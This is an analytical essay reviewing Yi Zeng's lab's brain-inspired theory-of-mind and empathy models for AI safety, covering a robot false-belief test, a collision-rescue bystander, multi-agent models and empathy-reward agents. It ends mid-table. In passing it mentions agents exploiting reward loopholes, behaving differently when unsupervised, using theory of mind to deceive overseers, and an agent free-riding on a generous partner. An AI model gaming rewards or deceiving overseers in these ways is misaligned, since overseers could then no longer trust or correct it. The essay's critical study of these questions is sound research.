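# Zhuoya Zhao and Yi Zeng's group on theory of mind and empathy as a basis for AI safety

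## What the group claims and the ideas it rests on

Zhuoya Zhao researches brain-inspired artificial intelligence, which borrows structures and learning rules from the nervous system. Zhao's papers come from Yi Zeng's team at the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, part of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. The papers are about theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent sees, believes, wants or will do. On the website of BrainCog, the lab's software project, Zhao states a long-term goal of developing a theory-of-mind network "for safe and interpretable decision-making".

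Behind the word "safe" lies a larger claim, which the group has assembled over several years. It holds that an AI agent able to understand others, and affected by their distress, will avoid harming them and will help them at its own expense. The claim has five steps:

1. The agent takes another's point of view.
2. It predicts that the other will come to harm.
3. That harm moves it, in the sense that the other's trouble changes the agent's own internal state.
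4. It acts to prevent the harm, at a cost to its own task.
5. This inner motive holds up in new situations better than rules imposed from outside.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, give the fullest version. They begin with a sense of self, add theory of mind and the sharing of emotion, and expect moral intuition and then altruistic behaviour to develop from these. They argue partly from evolution, following the philosopher Patricia Churchland in tracing morality to mammals' care for their offspring, which widened to mates, kin and groups. That history is decent evidence that empathy can produce care in mammals, but weaker evidence about machines. Natural selection shaped empathy in animals that needed one another to survive, and an engineer would have to supply some substitute for that need.

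### Who asserts which part

Zhao's own papers are about taking perspectives and predicting behaviour. *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that predicts when another agent is heading for a collision and steps in, even though it loses points by doing so. But the researchers fixed the helping response in advance, and nothing resembling distress triggers it. Zhao then turned to teamwork in two papers from 2023. In the later one, *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, November 2023), agents predict one another's observations to cooperate better, with no moral motive involved. This is Zhao's latest known paper on the subject. Zhao also co-authored *BrainCog* (2022), which describes the lab's software platform.

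Zhuoya Zhao's colleagues did the group's work on giving an agent a motive to help. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) models an agent that picks up a companion's pain. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Feifei Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes relieving another's distress rewarding to the agent. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has an agent imagine how its actions would affect others before it acts. Zhuoya Zhao is not an author of any of these papers, of *Super Co-alignment*, or of *CogToM* (2026), the lab's recent theory-of-mind benchmark for language models. Feifei Zhao, a co-author of Zhuoya Zhao's 2022 and 2023 papers, is a different person.

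The colleagues disagree a little about how far theory of mind leads an agent towards altruism. Tong and colleagues call it "a prerequisite for altruistic motivation" and build the motive directly on perspective-taking. Feifei Zhao and colleagues are less convinced, and write in their review of the field that most models of theory of mind have no direct bearing on altruistic decisions. They count the 2022 rescue agent among the few exceptions, but object that such work never gave agents a real conflict between their own interests and someone else's.

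They are also the main source for the claim that an inner motive keeps working where rules fail. They argue that designers cannot list every ethical situation, so rules written for one task fail in the next. Self-interested reasons for kindness, such as reputation or the hope of future cooperation, lapse when circumstances change. They expect empathy to be steadier because it is automatic. Their objections to rules and self-interest seem right, but they don't establish that empathy is steadier, because a learned empathic response may also generalise badly. Feifei Zhao and colleagues themselves concede that human empathy favours relatives and members of one's own group, which is an example of this failure.

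Zeng and colleagues take a more moderate position and keep outside oversight. People would still set boundaries and red lines, because an agent acting on its own standard of justice may misjudge what humans would prefer in a moral dilemma. The group also sees a need for oversight because theory of mind could help a system deceive its overseers. They want the inner motive to be in place early, while people can still control the systems, much as one teaches a child before it grows strong.

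### Theory of mind and the robot of 2020

The standard test of theory of mind uses a false belief. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look. Most four-year-olds point to the basket, while most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble really is. The test works because Sally's belief is false. If she had watched the move, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes.

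The lab's work on the subject starts with a robot version of this test. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, adapted an experiment on 18-month-old infants and first let humanoid robots learn two things from their own experience. The first was visual access, meaning what a robot can see. Over 160 trials, the experimenters showed a robot an object, then held a blindfold in front of its eyes, turned the robot around or moved the object, and asked where the object was. Some robots had an opaque blindfold and others a transparent one that looked identical from outside. Over another 50 trials, the robots learned object permanence, meaning that an object under a box is still there. No robot saw another robot wear the blindfold during training, so each could learn the blindfold's effect only from its own experience.

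In the test, the trained robot watched a blue robot. The experimenters hid a toy ladybird under a yellow box, blindfolded the blue robot, moved the toy under a green box, and removed the blindfold. They asked the trained robot to point first to where the blue robot would think the toy was, then to where the trained robot itself thought it was. A robot with experience of an opaque blindfold pointed to the yellow box for the blue robot and the green box for itself. A robot used to a transparent blindfold should point to the green box both times, since it should assume that the blue robot saw the move. The model passed this test and another in which the blue robot turned its back.

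In the model, separate modules named after brain areas store what the robot perceives and what the other robot perceives. The robot's own view dominates by default. When the two views conflict, an inhibition module suppresses the robot's own view, and the other robot's view passes first through the networks that learned about seeing and about hidden objects. Later, the same module suppresses the robot's own belief, so the other robot's belief determines where the robot points. Zeng and colleagues also imitated an immature brain by cutting these inhibitory connections or removing neurons, and found that this affected performance.

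This is a narrow achievement. The researchers laid out the pathways by hand, only two modules learned, there were two possible hiding places, and the wording of the question specified whose belief to report. It was also not the first machine to pass a Sally-Anne test. Rabinowitz and colleagues had done that in 2018 with a neural network in a gridworld, a small simulated board on which agents move one square at a time. The work is distinctive because the robot uses its own experience to understand another's mind. As Zhao and colleagues (2022) pointed out, a robot built this way can only understand agents that are just like itself. It would misread anyone more reckless or more careful. The false belief the robot reported also endangered nobody, and the robot had no reason to correct it.

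### Knowing about distress and sharing it

The group also calls theory of mind "cognitive empathy", as in its announcement of the 2022 rescue model, *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others*. The label can mislead because empathy implies caring in everyday speech, but an agent can infer that someone is afraid without being affected. Affective empathy, the other half, means coming to share another's emotional state on perceiving it.

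Feng, Zeng and Lu explain how the sharing might develop. A baby in distress cries and hears itself crying. Because the two happen together, the connection strengthens between the neurons that register the sound and those that produce it. When the baby later hears somebody else cry, the sound activates its own crying circuit, which activates the emotion that normally goes with crying. Neurons that respond both to doing something and to perceiving it are called mirror neurons, and the group's affective models all copy this arrangement. In the models, "pain" and "distress" are numerical states of a program, and the argument doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything.

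The group cites neuroscience that treats cognitive and emotional empathy as separable. Zeng and colleagues refer to a 2009 study of patients with brain lesions, in which Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues found a double dissociation, with damage to one region impairing emotional empathy and damage to another impairing cognitive empathy. If the same is true of machines, improving an agent's predictions of others will not by itself make it care about them. Zeng's slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* accordingly show cognitive and emotional empathy as separate stages on the way to altruism, and place the 2020 robot at the cognitive stage.

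### How the agents learn

To give an agent something like a motive, the group uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent observes its situation, or state, and chooses an action. A reward function then returns a number. Over many attempts the agent comes to prefer actions that lead to high totals. Many methods estimate those totals explicitly, as a value

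$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right]$$

where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards that follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

The reward function defines success completely. If it rewards reaching a door and omits the vase on the way, the agent will learn to knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. Researchers call such damage a side effect. One remedy is to add a penalty for every kind of damage, but the group considers outside rules of this sort too brittle. It favours intrinsic reward, a quantity that the agent computes internally and adds to the reward for its task, such as relief when another agent is out of trouble. A designer still has to write the formula for relief, so the contrast between an inner motive and an imposed rule is less clear than the group's language suggests.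 However, the designer specifies a general response to others' states instead of a list of forbidden acts.

Most of the lab's models are spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses as biological neurons do. Zhao and colleagues (2022) use a common simplified neuron with voltage $V$:

$$\tau_m\frac{dV}{dt}=-(V-V_{rest})+RI$$

Incoming current $I$, scaled by the resistance $R$, raises the neuron's voltage. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting level of −75 millivolts at a rate set by the time constant $\tau_m$ of 20 milliseconds. When the voltage crosses −55 millivolts, the neuron fires a pulse and resets. The researchers assign a group of neurons to each possible output and take the output whose group fires most as the network's answer.

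Learning changes the strength of the connections. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), the change depends on which neuron fires first. Let $\Delta t$ be the time of the sending neuron's pulse minus the time of the receiving neuron's pulse:

$$\text{STDP}(\Delta t)=\begin{cases}A_+\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_+} & \Delta t<0\\ -A_-\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_-} & \Delta t>0\end{cases}$$

The rule strengthens a connection when the sender fires just before the receiver, because the sender may have helped cause the receiver's pulse. It weakens the connection when the sender fires just after, which is too late to have helped. With Zhao's settings ($A_+=0.925$, $A_-=0.1$, and 20 milliseconds for both time constants), a sender's pulse contributes about +0.56 if it comes 10 milliseconds before the receiver's, and about −0.06 if it comes 10 milliseconds after.

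Timing alone tells the network what goes with what, as with the baby's cry, but carries no information about whether the result was any good. Reward-modulated plasticity (R-STDP) adds that. The timing effect goes first into a temporary tag on the connection, the eligibility trace $e$, which fades within milliseconds. The weight $w$ changes only when a reward $r$ arrives:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=e\,r$$

A positive reward makes the tagged change permanent, and a negative one reverses it. Dopamine plays roughly this role in the brain. The 2020 robot needed a teaching signal that supplied the correct answer, whereas R-STDP can work with a score alone. When Zhao and colleagues (2022) train a network to predict another agent's next move, the reward is +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, so it trains the network to be accurate rather than kind.

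### Two meanings of safety

In the 2022 paper, safety means keeping other agents out of danger caused by their own mistakes. An agent might walk towards a collision because a wall blocks its view or because it has learned to move carelessly. The AI with theory of mind watches the other agents and intervenes when it notices the danger.

Alignment research usually concerns whether an AI's own goals and behaviour fit what humans value or intend. For the extreme case, Zeng and colleagues quote OpenAI's question of how to make sure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intentions. Zhao and colleagues (2022) list standard problems from this literature, including side effects, agents that exploit loopholes in their reward function, and agents that behave differently when no supervisor is present. They distinguish their own work from this research. Their approach reduces the risk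 to an endangered agent through help from another agent, without trying to improve the endangered agent itself. They call this a new perspective on AI safety, and hope that such a model might one day protect people as well as artificial agents.

An agent can have one of these two kinds of safety without the other. A well-intentioned agent with poor theory of mind may stand by while someone walks into danger because it doesn't foresee the danger. An agent that is good at rescuing others can still have a bad goal, since the rescue mechanism never checks the agent's own goal. Protecting others bears on alignment only once concern for them is part of the agent's own reward and competes there with its task. Feifei Zhao and colleagues set out to make this change, as did Tong and colleagues.

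## 2022–2023: Zhao's models that predict what others will do

Zhao and colleagues (2022) extended the work on the 2020 robot to agents that differ from the observer, and to false beliefs that can cause harm. In their simulation, walls hide agents from one another, so an agent can step into a square it wrongly believes is free and collide with another agent. A bystander with a better view can stop it. The agents also differ in how carefully they move, so the bystander must work out what kind of agent it is watching.

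### Four modules and a rule

The researchers built the bystander's model from four modules, based on different brain areas and arranged in a fixed order. They preferred this to one large network because people can interpret each module's output, and because a new feature in the task requires retraining only the module that handles it.

**Perspective taking** estimates what the other agent can see. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe this in *Brain-Cog* as the overlap of two grids. One grid has a 1 for every square visible from the other agent's position and a 0 for every hidden square. The second grid has a 1 wherever there is an object. The overlap contains only the objects that the other agent can see. Suppose a bystander watches two pedestrians approach a corner from different sides. The second pedestrian stands on a square hidden from the first, so the overlap leaves out the second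 pedestrian. The bystander now represents the first pedestrian's false belief that the way is clear. The module does not learn because its connections are fixed, and the method assumes that the bystander already knows the layout of the board.

**Policy inference** guesses the other agent's style of behaviour. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its moves, and the researchers produced three kinds of agent by training them with different rewards. The reckless kind received

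$$r=\frac{D_{t-1}-D_t}{D_{t-1}}$$

where $D_t$ is its distance from its goal at time $t$. Moving from five squares away to four earns 0.2, and moving further away earns a negative reward. The experienced kind had the same reward but lost 5 points for a collision, so it learned to avoid agents that it could see. The cautious kind also earned reward for moving away from a wall when it was next to one. Walls create the blind spots, so a cautious agent keeps away from places where its beliefs are likely to be wrong.

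The module tells these styles apart by comparing the visible agents' current positions with those one step earlier, and it also uses its own previous guess. It has 18 output neurons, six for each style. It learns by R-STDP, the reward-modulated rule described earlier, with a reward of $1-2d$, where $d$ is the gap between the guessed style and the true one. Training therefore requires someone to supply the true style. In the tests, the bystander has to infer the style from the other agent's movements alone.

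**Action prediction** uses the estimated view and the inferred style to predict which of five moves the other agent will make (up, down, left, right or stay). Two agents with the same view may act differently if their styles differ. In one of the researchers' examples, a wall hides a danger from a pedestrian. The bystander predicts that an experienced pedestrian, who avoids only visible dangers, will walk on, and that a cautious one will step away from the wall.

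**State evaluation** works out where that move would take the pedestrian and classifies the result as safe or unsafe. This module learns by timing alone, without reward. Its danger neurons fire in a collision, so "unsafe" means only a collision.

If the pedestrian's predicted next state is safe, the bystander carries on towards its own goal, but if it is unsafe, the bystander will "help with fixed policy", meaning it stops the pedestrian from making the move. The designers wrote this response in rather than having the bystander learn it.

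### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained the model for 300 episodes on boards of 7 × 7 squares. An episode is one run of the game, which ends when every agent has finished. The training boards held either two agents, or one agent and some walls. The test boards held walls and three agents, namely the bystander and two pedestrians, each with its own goal. The walls and starting positions were random and did not exactly match those in training. Pedestrian 1 was always reckless. Pedestrian 2 was reckless, experienced or cautious, with 100 trials of each type, and the bystander did not know which type it faced.

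Each agent received a score at the end:

$$P=\max(50-3t-L_{collision}-L_{help},\,0)$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps the agent took to reach its goal, $L_{collision}$ is 40 if it collided with another agent, and $L_{help}$ is 10 if it helped somebody. For a trip of six steps, an agent scores 32 if it neither collides nor helps, and 22 if it helps. If it collides, the formula gives −8, which counts as 0.

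With these numbers, helping is a sacrifice for the bystander but often benefits the group. Suppose that both pedestrians have six-step trips, and that stopping one of them delays it by a step. The bystander loses 10 points and the delayed pedestrian loses 3, for a total of 13. In a collision, the two pedestrians would lose 64 points between them. Intervening therefore raises the three agents' expected total score if the chance of a collision is above 13/64, or about one in five. The bystander itself can gain only if the pedestrian is about to walk into it.

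The researchers also ran the 2020 model in the same experiment. The bystander's average scores, with their spreads, were:

| Style of pedestrian 2 | Bystander with the 2022 model | Bystander with the 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 35.93 ± 3.83 | 36.00 ± 3.74 |
| Experienced | 37.28 ± 2.42 | 36.18 ± 3.77 |
| Cautious | 37.76 ± 0.82 | 36.26 ± 3.58 |

With the 2022 model, the bystander loses 1.83 more points per trial when the pedestrian is reckless than when it is cautious. Each intervention deducts 10 points, so if the bystander's own trips were otherwise alike, it intervened about 18 more times per 100 trials in the reckless condition. The same calculation for the 2020 model gives about three more. That fits the researchers' conclusion that the older model cannot respond differently to agents with different policies.

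The pattern of the gains also makes sense. The bystander in this experiment was reckless, so the 2020 model, which projects the bystander's own habits onto the pedestrian, should work well when the pedestrian is reckless too. In that case the two models perform almost equally. The 2022 model does better when the pedestrian differs from the bystander. With a cautious pedestrian, it saves 1.5 points, or about 15 interventions in 100 trials. These differences are small compared with the spreads, but they are decent evidence that inferring the pedestrian's style helped.

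However, the bystander's score is a poor measure of safety. It reflects how little the bystander lost through its own actions, and a bystander that never helped anyone would usually score higher still. The outcomes for pedestrians matter more, but Zhao and colleagues present them only in histograms, without collision rates. The histograms compare trials with and without the 2022 model in the bystander. With the model, reckless and experienced pedestrians ran into danger less often, and reckless ones achieved more high scores. Cautious pedestrians did about as well either way.

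Some risk remained for the cautious pedestrians. The researchers argue that one can ignore this risk when judging the model, because cautious agents sometimes behave erratically on random boards. That seems backwards for a safety test, since a rescuer especially needs to watch people who behave erratically. Ignoring the risk also leaves the comparison with the 2020 model incomplete. The older model apparently stopped cautious pedestrians more often, but the researchers compare the two models only on the bystander's score, so it is unclear whether those extra interventions were wasted or whether some of them prevented collisions.

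The histograms also may not show that the bystander needs theory of mind, because stopping agents that are about to collide will reduce collisions however the bystander identifies them. A harder test would compare the model with a crude rule, such as stopping anybody who is about to pass a blind corner. If the rule prevented as many collisions with as few interventions, the bystander would not need theory of mind for this task.

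The range of dangers was also narrow. Gorgan Mohammadi and Ganjtabesh (2024), in *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning*, describe the safety measure as based on the number of collisions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one kind of risk, and only one risk at a time. The bystander never had to choose between two people in danger or decide whether a small risk justified interrupting somebody.

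### Why the bystander helps

The announcement *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* presents this model as an effort towards "Brain-inspired Ethical AI". The bystander helps others even though doing so hinders its own task, so its behaviour is altruistic in the sense used here. But the experiment gives little evidence that it helps because it understands them.

The bystander's own policy was the reckless one. Its training rewarded it for approaching its goal, regardless of what happened to others, and did not include the pedestrians' scores or the 10-point penalty for helping. It stopped pedestrians because the designers had connected the "unsafe" output to an intervention. If they had connected it to "carry on" instead, the bystander would have prevented no collisions, even though its predictions would have been just as accurate.

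Like the pointing in the 2020 experiment, the rescue shows what the model has inferred about another agent. *Brain-Cog* fits this reading, as Zeng and colleagues judge whether the model works by its rescue behaviour.

The 2022 bystander cannot be evidence for the group's larger claim that an inner motive will hold up where rules imposed from outside fail, because its helpfulness is itself such a rule. If the aim is only to keep people safe, the source of the behaviour may not matter. A fixed rule is easy to inspect, and an engineer who wants a machine to prevent collisions might reasonably prefer one to a learned motive.

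The same goes for the researchers' claim that the model is "rational" because it helps as much as possible while minimising its own losses. The bystander never weighs its losses against the pedestrian's danger. It would make the same decisions if helping lost it 30 points instead of 10. It saves points with cautious pedestrians because it predicts, usually correctly, that they don't need help.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers a useful way to express the gap. Cuzzolin describes an agent that adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to do as well as possible on a changing set of goals:

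$$\arg\max_{\theta}\; h\big(g_1(t),\dots,g_{N(t)}(t)\big)$$

Each $g$ is one goal at time $t$, $N(t)$ is the number of goals the agent has at that time, and $h$ combines the goals into a single quantity, for example as a weighted sum. Cuzzolin treats theory-of-mind goals, such as predicting others accurately or reducing uncertainty about them, as only some of the agent's goals, and the rest can be anything. Better performance on the prediction goals therefore does not determine how the agent will use its predictions. In the 2022 model, training improved the bystander's progress towards its goal, its recognition of styles, its forecasts of moves and its judgement of danger, but none of these is a goal of keeping the pedestrian safe.

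Prediction is still important. Cuzzolin considers theory of mind useful for alignment and safety, because a machine that can explain people's behaviour may also cope better with rare situations. An agent meant to help would need something like Zhao's four modules to notice that a pedestrian was about to walk into danger behind a wall. Tong and colleagues count Zhao's work among the biologically inspired approaches to altruistic decisions, but doubt that existing methods can resolve conflicts between another's interests, damage to the surroundings and the agent's own task. The 2022 bystander follows a fixed rule, so it never has to decide how to resolve such a conflict.

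Zhao and colleagues proposed adding a model of mirror neurons to help the system understand others' actions, and developing the system until it could make reasonable trade-offs between ethical theories. Zhao's next two papers addressed a different problem.

### Cooperation and competition

Both papers from 2023 concern multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at the same time and the result of one agent's move depends on what the others do. This is harder than learning alone because a move that worked before may fail once the other agents change their behaviour. Standard methods mostly have each agent choose its move from what it observes. Zhao also gave each agent a forecast of the other agents' moves.

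MAToM, the first of the two models, predicts what others will do with two modules. The Self module uses the agent's own experience, roughly by estimating what the agent would do in their place. The Other module uses observations of the others. Each agent then adjusts its behaviour to the predicted actions.

An agent could benefit from having both a Self module and an Other module. With only the first, it would have the 2020 robot's problem with anyone unlike itself, and with only the second, it would have little basis for predicting what a stranger would do. Cuzzolin argues that a machine should start by using its own reasoning to simulate agents it knows nothing about, then build more specific models as evidence accumulates.

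Zhao tested MAToM in cooperative and competitive tasks. In both, agents with the theory-of-mind modules earned higher rewards than agents trained by traditional methods. The cooperative result is encouraging for anyone who wants machines to work well together, but the competitive result reveals more about the group's claim, because predicting a rival's next move helps an agent beat it. The same ability helped agents work together or defeat one another, depending on what the task rewarded. If understanding others led to concern for them by itself, one would expect some sign of it in the competitive tasks, such as an agent giving up reward to spare its opponent, but the result Zhao reports there is higher reward.

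If an agent keeps a separate model of every other agent, the number of models grows with the size of the group. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues (November 2023) developed a "theory of collective mind", in which the whole team shares a single network that condenses everyone's observations into a common internal state. The network uses this state to predict the agents' observations, actions and rewards. The agents can then practise against these predictions, in what the researchers call an imaginative space, and need less experience of the real game.

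The tasks were all cooperative:

- In cooperative navigation, two, three or four agents have to cover the same number of goals within 25 steps, and they receive a shared reward.
- Heterogeneous navigation is similar, except that half the agents are large and slow and the other half small and fast.
- In battles from the computer game StarCraft II, the agents control one army and the game's own program controls the other.

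The collective model learned faster and scored higher than several standard methods. It also beat MAToM on all five navigation tasks after 300,000 training steps. In cooperative navigation with three agents, for example, it averaged −137.64 against MAToM's −203.10 (higher is better). In heterogeneous navigation with two agents, it averaged 57.22 against MAToM's 4.84. What the network had learned in one StarCraft battle also helped agents learn others faster.

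Training the collective model means minimising the sum of four errors:

$$L=L_{act}+L_{obs}+L_{rew}+L_{KL}$$

The first three terms are errors in predicting actions, observations and rewards. The fourth measures the difference between the internal state the network expected and the one it inferred after seeing what happened. The formula has no moral term, so it doesn't penalize an agent for causing another agent's loss.

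Predicting rewards comes closest to what an altruistic agent would need, since it estimates how well things will go for others. But the agents use these predictions to learn how to increase their own returns. In cooperative navigation the reward is shared, so an agent that covers a goal for its teammates also benefits and gives nothing up. In StarCraft, the agents cooperate to destroy the opposing army. Zhao and colleagues leave moral intuition to future work and hope to develop it through theory of mind and other social abilities.

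## 2024–2025: Two models that reward an agent for helping

Two later models from the lab replace the fixed helping rule of 2022 with a reward for helping, which competes with the reward for the agent's own task. One model bases the helping reward on shared distress, and the other bases it on imagined consequences.

### Relief as a reward

The model of shared distress builds on the rescue agent that Feng, Zeng and Lu built in 2022. When their agent collided with a dangerous object, its steering reversed, and the model treated the resulting prediction errors as pain. When a companion later turned red from the same damage, the agent shared its pain and learned to reach a switch that freed the companion. But the agent had no other goal that helping could interfere with.

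Feifei Zhao and colleagues gave the agent a competing goal. Their model works in four steps:

1. The agent explores a gridworld and runs into danger. Its distress neurons fire, its colour changes from green to red, and it sees the change. As with the baby's cry, the close timing strengthens the connections between the neurons involved.
2. A companion turns red. Through the same connections, the sight of red activates the agent's own distress neurons.
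3. The distress neurons inhibit a group of simulated dopamine neurons, so dopamine falls below its expected level.
4. The companion turns green again. The agent's distress neurons stop firing and dopamine rises above its expected level, which the agent receives as a reward.

The agent reacts to distress that is already visible. It never works out what the companion believes or will do next, so the model covers the later steps of the group's claim (being moved and acting) but not the earlier ones (taking a perspective and predicting harm).

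The reward from empathy is

$$DA_{in\text{-}emp}=\alpha\,[S(t)-P(t)]$$

where $S(t)$ is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, $P(t)$ is the rate the agent expected, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researchers set to 30. After every step, $P$ moves a fifth of the way towards $S$. The agent's total reward is the sum

$$R_{moral}=R_{self\text{-}task}+DA_{in\text{-}emp}$$

and R-STDP adjusts the agent's choices to increase it.

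In the main experiment, the agent earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for every step. Its companion wanders through a danger zone and gets into trouble at a random moment, when the agent may be close to its goal. The agent can relieve the companion by reaching a second square. With empathy at full strength, the agent turned back, relieved the companion and then finished its task. With no empathy, it walked on to its goal four squares away, although the rescue square was only two away.

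The researchers varied empathy by adding inhibitory connections to the distress neurons. They measured its level as the firing rate of those neurons, and counted how often the trained agent helped:

| Empathy level | Rescues in every 10 episodes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

At levels of 80% and above, the distance to the rescue square made almost no difference. Agents in the middle of the range helped mainly when the square was near.

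Feifei Zhao and colleagues also define an "altruistic preference", the empathy reward divided by the sum of the empathy reward and the task reward. The agent began helping when this ratio passed 0.473. With a task reward of 10, that requires an empathy reward of about 9. Since $\alpha$ is 30, dopamine firing has to exceed expectation by about 0.3. If the researchers had set $\alpha$ to 3, the same relief would have produced an empathy reward of 0.9, and the agent would presumably have ignored its companion.

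They report that altruistic preference rises with empathy, and note that this agrees with a study of human volunteers. I would give this agreement little weight, because the design nearly guarantees it. Stronger firing of the distress neurons produces a larger empathy reward, and altruistic preference is defined as that reward's share of the total. The finding that agents help more is a little more informative, since it shows that the learning rule can turn the extra reward into rescues. Helping also required only a modest sacrifice, because the agent could still collect its 10 points after a rescue and only had to take extra steps.

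### The snowdrift game

Feifei Zhao and colleagues then put three agents on a board with ten snowdrifts. Whenever an agent clears one, all three gain 6 points, and the agent that cleared it pays 4. With empathy, the model cleared about 8.5 drifts per game. The researchers compared it with four other methods:

| Method | How it works | Drifts cleared |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Standard reinforcement learning on the agent's own reward | 4.28 |
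| Empathic DQN | Judges another agent's situation by the agent's own policy | 4.59 |
| Inequity aversion | Changes the reward to discourage unequal outcomes | 6.2 |
| Prosocial learning | Agents share their rewards during training | 6.71 |

This game tests free-riding more than sacrifice. An agent that clears a drift gains a net 2 points, but it would gain the full 6 if another agent did the work. A purely selfish agent that expected nobody else to act should therefore clear the snow itself.

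It is therefore puzzling that the researchers' own model, with empathy set to zero, cleared only about 0.3 drifts, far fewer than the selfish DQN agents. The two learning methods evidently behave very differently even without empathy, so the model's lead over the other methods may come partly from how it learns. The comparison with prosocial learning raises a similar doubt. Each cleared drift adds 14 points to the group's total, so agents that share rewards gain by clearing all ten, and their shortfall looks more like a failure to learn than a weaker motive. Better evidence comes from varying empathy within the model, where the number of drifts cleared rose from 0.3 at zero empathy to 1.3 at 25%, 4.6 at 50%, and about 8.5 at the top two levels.

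An agent's behaviour depended on its partner. An agent at 75% empathy cleared less snow when its partner was at 100%, because it let the partner do the work. So even a fairly strong empathy reward did not stop an agent from exploiting a more generous partner. With a partner at 50%, the 75% agent waited until the partner had cleared a drift and showed distress at the effort, then cleared one to relieve that distress. With partners who rarely cleared anything, it worked almost as hard as a fully empathic agent.

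Empathy also depended on agents being able to see the others. Fully empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts when they could see the whole 8 × 8 board, but only 6.8 when each could see just a 3 × 3 area.

In a final demonstration, a small humanoid robot called out "Stop it!" when somebody bent another robot's arm. The robot that spoke had learned to associate the bending of its own arm with pain. However, the researchers gave it the other robot's joint signals, so it didn't have to recognise the injury by sight.

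### How the paper changed

The October 2024 version called the work a "feasible solution" for developing ethical AI, but the November 2025 revision calls it a "preliminary exploration", which fits the evidence better.

The first version based the reward function on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall welfare. The revision instead appeals to deontology, which judges acts by whether they fulfill duties, and states the agent's duty as "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress." The agent at 95% empathy follows this duty fairly well, but the formula is still a sum in which enough task reward can outweigh another's distress. The agent at 70% skips some rescues because they are too far away, and distance would not normally cancel a duty.

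### Smashing the vat

Tong and colleagues published the other model in January 2025. They based their experiment on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save another child who had fallen in. The story involves two conflicts, since the rescue destroys property and interrupts whatever the rescuer was doing.

In their gridworld, the agent earns 1.00 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can move, wait, or smash every vat directly next to it. If the agent walks into a vat, it is trapped until the episode ends. The task reward includes nothing for saving people or sparing vats, so any concern for either has to come from outside that reward.

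It comes from 30 imaginary goals, each a reward function that assigns random numbers between 0 and 1 to what the agent does in each state. For each goal, the agent learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$, much like the $Q(s,a)$ defined earlier. It learns all 30 from its ordinary movements on the real board. No single goal matters, but together the values indicate how well placed the agent is to pursue goals in general. An agent stuck in a vat can reach almost nothing, so nearly all of its values should be low.

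The agent uses these values to judge side effects. It compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$R_{nse}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\min\big(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of imaginary goals. The formula counts only losses. Smashing a vat is irreversible, so it rules out every future in which the vat stays intact. This part of the method adapts attainable utility preservation, an earlier technique for discouraging side effects. The method compares each action with waiting at the present moment, so the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action and is never penalized for waiting.

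The empathy term applies the same values to the other person's state:

$$R_{emp}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s^{others},a)-Q_i(s^{others},\varnothing)\big)$$

This time both gains and losses count. The total reward is

$$R_{total}=\frac{R_{env}-\alpha R_{nse}+\beta R_{emp}}{(\alpha+\beta)/2}$$

where $R_{env}$ is the task reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights chosen by the researchers ($\alpha$ has a different meaning here from the dopamine constant above).

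Suppose that there are only two imaginary goals, that both weights are 10, and that the agent is standing next to a vat with a child inside. All the values in this example are invented:

| | Agent's value if it waits | Agent's value if it smashes | Child's value if the agent waits | Child's value if the agent smashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Goal 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

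The agent loses 0.4 on the first goal, and its gain on the second doesn't count, so the side-effect penalty is 0.2. The child gains 0.9 and 0.5, so the empathy term is 0.7. Smashing the vat scores $(-0.01-2+7)/10$, or about 0.50, and waiting scores −0.001, so the agent smashes it. If the vat is empty, the empathy term is zero and smashing scores about −0.20, so the agent leaves the vat alone.

### What each term contributed

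Tong and colleagues trained agents with and without each term in six layouts. These are some of the results, as fractions averaged over the last 100 episodes of training:

| Layout and measure | Task reward only | Task and side-effect penalty | Task and empathy term | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trapped: vats left whole | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Person trapped on the agent's route: rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
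| Person trapped off to the side: rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
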